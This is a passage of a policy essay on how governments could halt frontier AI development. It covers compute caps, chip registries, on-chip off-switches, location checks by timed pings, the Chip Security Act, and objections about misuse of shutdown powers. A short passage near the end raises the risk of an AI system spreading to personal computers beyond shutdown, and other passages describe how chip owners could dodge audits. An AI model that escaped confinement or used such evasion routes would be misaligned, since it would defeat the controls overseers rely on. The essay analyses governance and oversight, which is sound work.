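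The largest difference between the mining ban and an AI halt is how much the government values the industry. The planning commission justified the ban by arguing that mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy or to technology. It also told officials to distinguish miners from cloud computing and other digital industries it wanted to protect. AI is a national priority, and provinces compete to host it. State ownership of the grid and telecom companies would make orders easier to give, but those companies would lose revenue and investments that the state had encouraged them to make.

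### Electricity controls on AI data centers since 2025

In a power shortage, AI data centers would probably be among the last businesses to lose electricity. Shanghai's rationing plan for winter 2025, set out in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于印发《2025年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案》的通知* (2025), protects households and gives priority to several groups of companies, including "strategic emerging industries", an official category that covers AI. State Grid's Shanghai company proposed the plan and must confirm with each affected customer how that customer will reduce demand. Officials could use the same procedure to limit AI data centers but would have to reverse the order of priority.

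Other controls affect how data centers are built and equipped. The planning commission set a target for new data centers in the national computing hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering subsidies that cut large data centers' electricity bills by up to half, but only if they used Chinese chips. To administer those subsidies, local officials need to know which chips each data center contains, which electricity meters don't record.

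## Proposals for preparing a shutdown in advance

Chinese officials shut down most of the country's bitcoin mining within weeks in 2021, partly because power companies already had records showing where the miners were. The US government has no comparable record of AI chips. Some researchers want governments to build one in advance, along with the equipment and legal powers to act on it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this combination an "Off Switch". They favor a halt, but argue that even people who don't should want governments to be able to order one.

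### What a government would build first

Barnett bases his plan on a single rule, that nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computing. Four other measures make the rule enforceable:

1. Officials track the production of AI chips, so that new ones go only to monitored data centers.
2. Owners of clusters above a certain size move their chips into those data centers.
3. Monitoring equipment there checks that the chips are not doing forbidden training and guards against tampering.
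4. The government restricts research that would let labs reach the same results with much less computing.

People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous. Barnett designed the plan for rival states that inspect one another, but each state would first have to carry it out at home.

Much of the consolidation of AI chips into large data centers has already happened for commercial reasons. The New Carlisle campus, for example, holds hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Chips held by smaller owners are harder to consolidate. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases, since they could rent from cloud companies instead. He also expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make them.

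Barnett and colleagues rated how ready each part of such a system was in 2025. They found no technical obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centers or setting a computing threshold. Moving chips into registered data centers would take significant effort. Controls built into the chips had no working prototypes.

If nobody trusts the monitoring, Barnett's last resort is to power down or disconnect the chips and have inspectors confirm it. This is easier to verify than a ban on training alone, because an electricity meter can show that the accelerators are off, but it also prevents everyone from using existing models. Barnett also proposes resident inspectors, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at American nuclear plants. An inspector who already worked at New Carlisle could probably confirm a shutdown the same day, while one sent from Washington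 would first have to learn which machines were which.

### Which tools work now

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into those that monitor computing, those that verify what a lab says about it, and those that enforce a rule. Seven are for enforcement:

| Tool | How it restrains a lab | Ready now? | Needs new chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access control | The provider suspends the customer | Yes | No |
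| Export controls | The government blocks shipments abroad | Yes | No |
| Computing licenses | The lab needs permission for large training runs | Yes, if labs report their own runs | Only if the chip enforces the license |
| Controls on chipmaking | The government restricts equipment and monitors factories | Partly | No |
| Networking limits | Chips cannot join into large clusters | Not yet; limits outside the chip are closest | Only for limits inside the chip |
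| Off-switches | The chip stops unless someone renews its permission | No | Yes |
| Remote slowing or disabling | An authority withholds the renewal | No | Yes |

These ratings concern engineering. A government may still lack the legal authority, as the United States does for suspending a domestic cloud customer.

The most detailed design for an off-switch puts thousands of security circuits on each chip. Every circuit has an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and a regulator tops it up by sending a digitally signed license. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuits introduce faults that make the chip useless. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. In another design, a chip without a valid license slows to 1% of its normal speed.

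With either design, a government could start a halt by doing nothing, and the lab's managers could not simply ignore it. But a fault in the licensing system could also stop chips that hospitals and banks use.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop off-switches, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. If work began today, a government could start relying on them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then it would have to use tools that work on existing machines.

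Ansari rates cloud suspensions and licenses as a strong fit for domestic regulation and off-switches as a poor one. That seems right, because a government can send inspectors to a data center on its own territory. Off-switches would be more useful against a country that refused to admit inspectors.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from manufacture to disposal. The Commerce Department could then find out which data center had received a given batch of Nvidia chips, which Nvidia may not know. Ansari thinks a registry needs only ordinary engineering work. But it would rely on owners' reports, so officials would also need a way to check them.

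One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone has stolen the key. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

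IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software to verify where chips are is feasible and fairly cheap, and would work best alongside a registry. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Congress is considering location checks to stop chip smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of check. Only physical inspections and timed messages, known as pings, met all their standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted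 chips per dollar than pings in any of them. But Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations, and CSET recommends adding a small number of inspections.

The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on March 26, 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the bill would go into the Senate's annual defense act, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, with a final text due in December, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

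Under the committee's version, the commerce secretary would have a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The mechanism could be pings or periodic audits. Rehman, who supports stricter rules, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit and put them back afterwards. Commerce could also keep a record of where every exported chip was and who used it, though the bill would not require this.

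The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. It already offers customers a monitoring tool that can indicate which country a chip is in (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026).

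The Act would do little to enforce a domestic halt, because it covers only chips that leave the United States or move around abroad. Congress could require the same technology in domestic chips, but a chip's location would not show whether it was training a model.

### Why a halt weakens

The range of improvement in training methods that Barnett reports, 3 to 60 times a year, shows how quickly a fixed limit on computing would lose force. If a run needs G chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the same run will need G / r^t chips after t years. For a run that needs 100,000 GPUs now:

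| Time from now | GPUs needed at 3× a year | GPUs needed at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 58,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 years | 11,000 | 28 |

By the third year, the faster rate implies that a run would need less than one GPU, which is a good reason to doubt that the rate could last. The calculation also assumes that the type of chip and the length of the run stay the same. A lab willing to wait three times as long could use a third as many chips without improving its methods.

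Even the slow rate would soon make enforcement harder. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, 100,000 H100s would draw about 220 megawatts. A year later, an equivalent run would need only 33,000 H100s, which would draw about 73 megawatts, just below the 75 megawatts at which Texas treats a customer as a large load. At the faster rate, the run would need less than 4 megawatts, an amount many ordinary data centers use.

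The government could keep lowering its limit, but each reduction would affect more universities and businesses that had nothing to do with frontier AI. Alternatively, it could slow the improvement in methods, partly by halting experiments as well as final training runs. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some research directly if they wanted a halt to last more than a few months. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would invite a First Amendment challenge.

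Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, because training processes an enormous amount of text in a few months. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, while generating a token takes about two per weight. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the computation used to train it could have generated about 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

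A government can shut down a public AI service fairly easily, because a company serving a billion people needs huge data centers. But someone with a copy of the weights could keep using the model privately on one server. A single user mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights, and a server with eight Nvidia H200s has about 1.1 terabytes, just enough for the largest open models.

### What suppliers cannot control

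Orders to suppliers work best when a lab trains in one large data center. Researchers are developing ways to spread training across distant sites over ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether these methods can keep up. If they do, no single cloud company or utility could see or stop the whole run.

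Suppliers also cannot recall model weights that have spread, and training leaves many copies on different machines, as Barnett points out. Barnett and colleagues think an AI system confined to data centers would be fairly simple to shut down, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers.

Some computers may be in places that officials do not know about or cannot inspect. Barnett is particularly concerned about military sites, whose owners may refuse to take part in tracking. In a domestic halt, the refusal might come from another part of the same government. A registry of new chips would reduce the number that disappear, but it could not locate those already missing.

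### Objections to standing shutdown powers

Critics of chip tracking say it would cost a great deal and reveal little. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale. It gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Closer monitoring would reveal more, but Ansari warns that it could also expose trade secrets and personal information.

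The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that pings protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips, because officials could check where the chips went. For a domestic halt, the burden of tracking chips depends largely on how long the halt must last. In the first months, officials could focus on a few dozen very large sites that utilities already know about. They would need to track small clusters only later, as better methods made them capable of frontier training.

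Others would accept less certainty. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers of measures instead. Barnett acknowledges that a government relying on legal liability or on reports from AI companies might not need comprehensive monitoring, but believes this approach would provide less safety. Barnett and colleagues add that waiting could lead to more intrusion, because a government would have to watch far more computers after a dangerous model spreads. This argument is persuasive if such a model is likely, but much less so for someone who expects AI to cause smaller harms that courts can compensate.

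The most serious objection is that officials would misuse the power. The R Street Institute argues that the June order against Anthropic created a tool that any administration could use against "any lab, model, or company that becomes inconvenient", without having to show harm. It wants durable and predictable rules instead. Ansari adds that established AI companies might influence the regulator and use it against smaller rivals or open-source researchers. Events in 2026 provide some support for these concerns. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and Commerce withdrew its June order before any court could review it.

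One reply is to divide control. Ansari describes proposals under which a chip would need approval from a majority of several governments. That would be slow to arrange and would give foreign governments a say over American data centers. Within the United States, Congress could instead write limits into a halt law:

- A statutory trigger would say what officials must find before they act, such as a specific dangerous ability in a model. Lutnick's June letter rested on a general risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.
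- An outside assessment would require technical experts who do not work for the official issuing the order to test the model and put their findings in writing.
- Court review would let the lab challenge the order within days, while the order stayed in force for a short, fixed period.

Congress could give AI shutdown orders the same time limit as emergency orders to protect the power grid, which expire after 15 days unless the energy secretary renews them. Evaluations by governments or independent experts are also practical, since Barnett and colleagues found no technical obstacle to them.

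The trigger for a shutdown would be the hardest part to write. Barnett says that tests often miss the abilities that matter and that nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. A narrow definition might therefore miss a dangerous model, while a broad one would leave officials with much of the discretion that critics fear. Judges might not read loose wording narrowly either, since the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" broadly in September.
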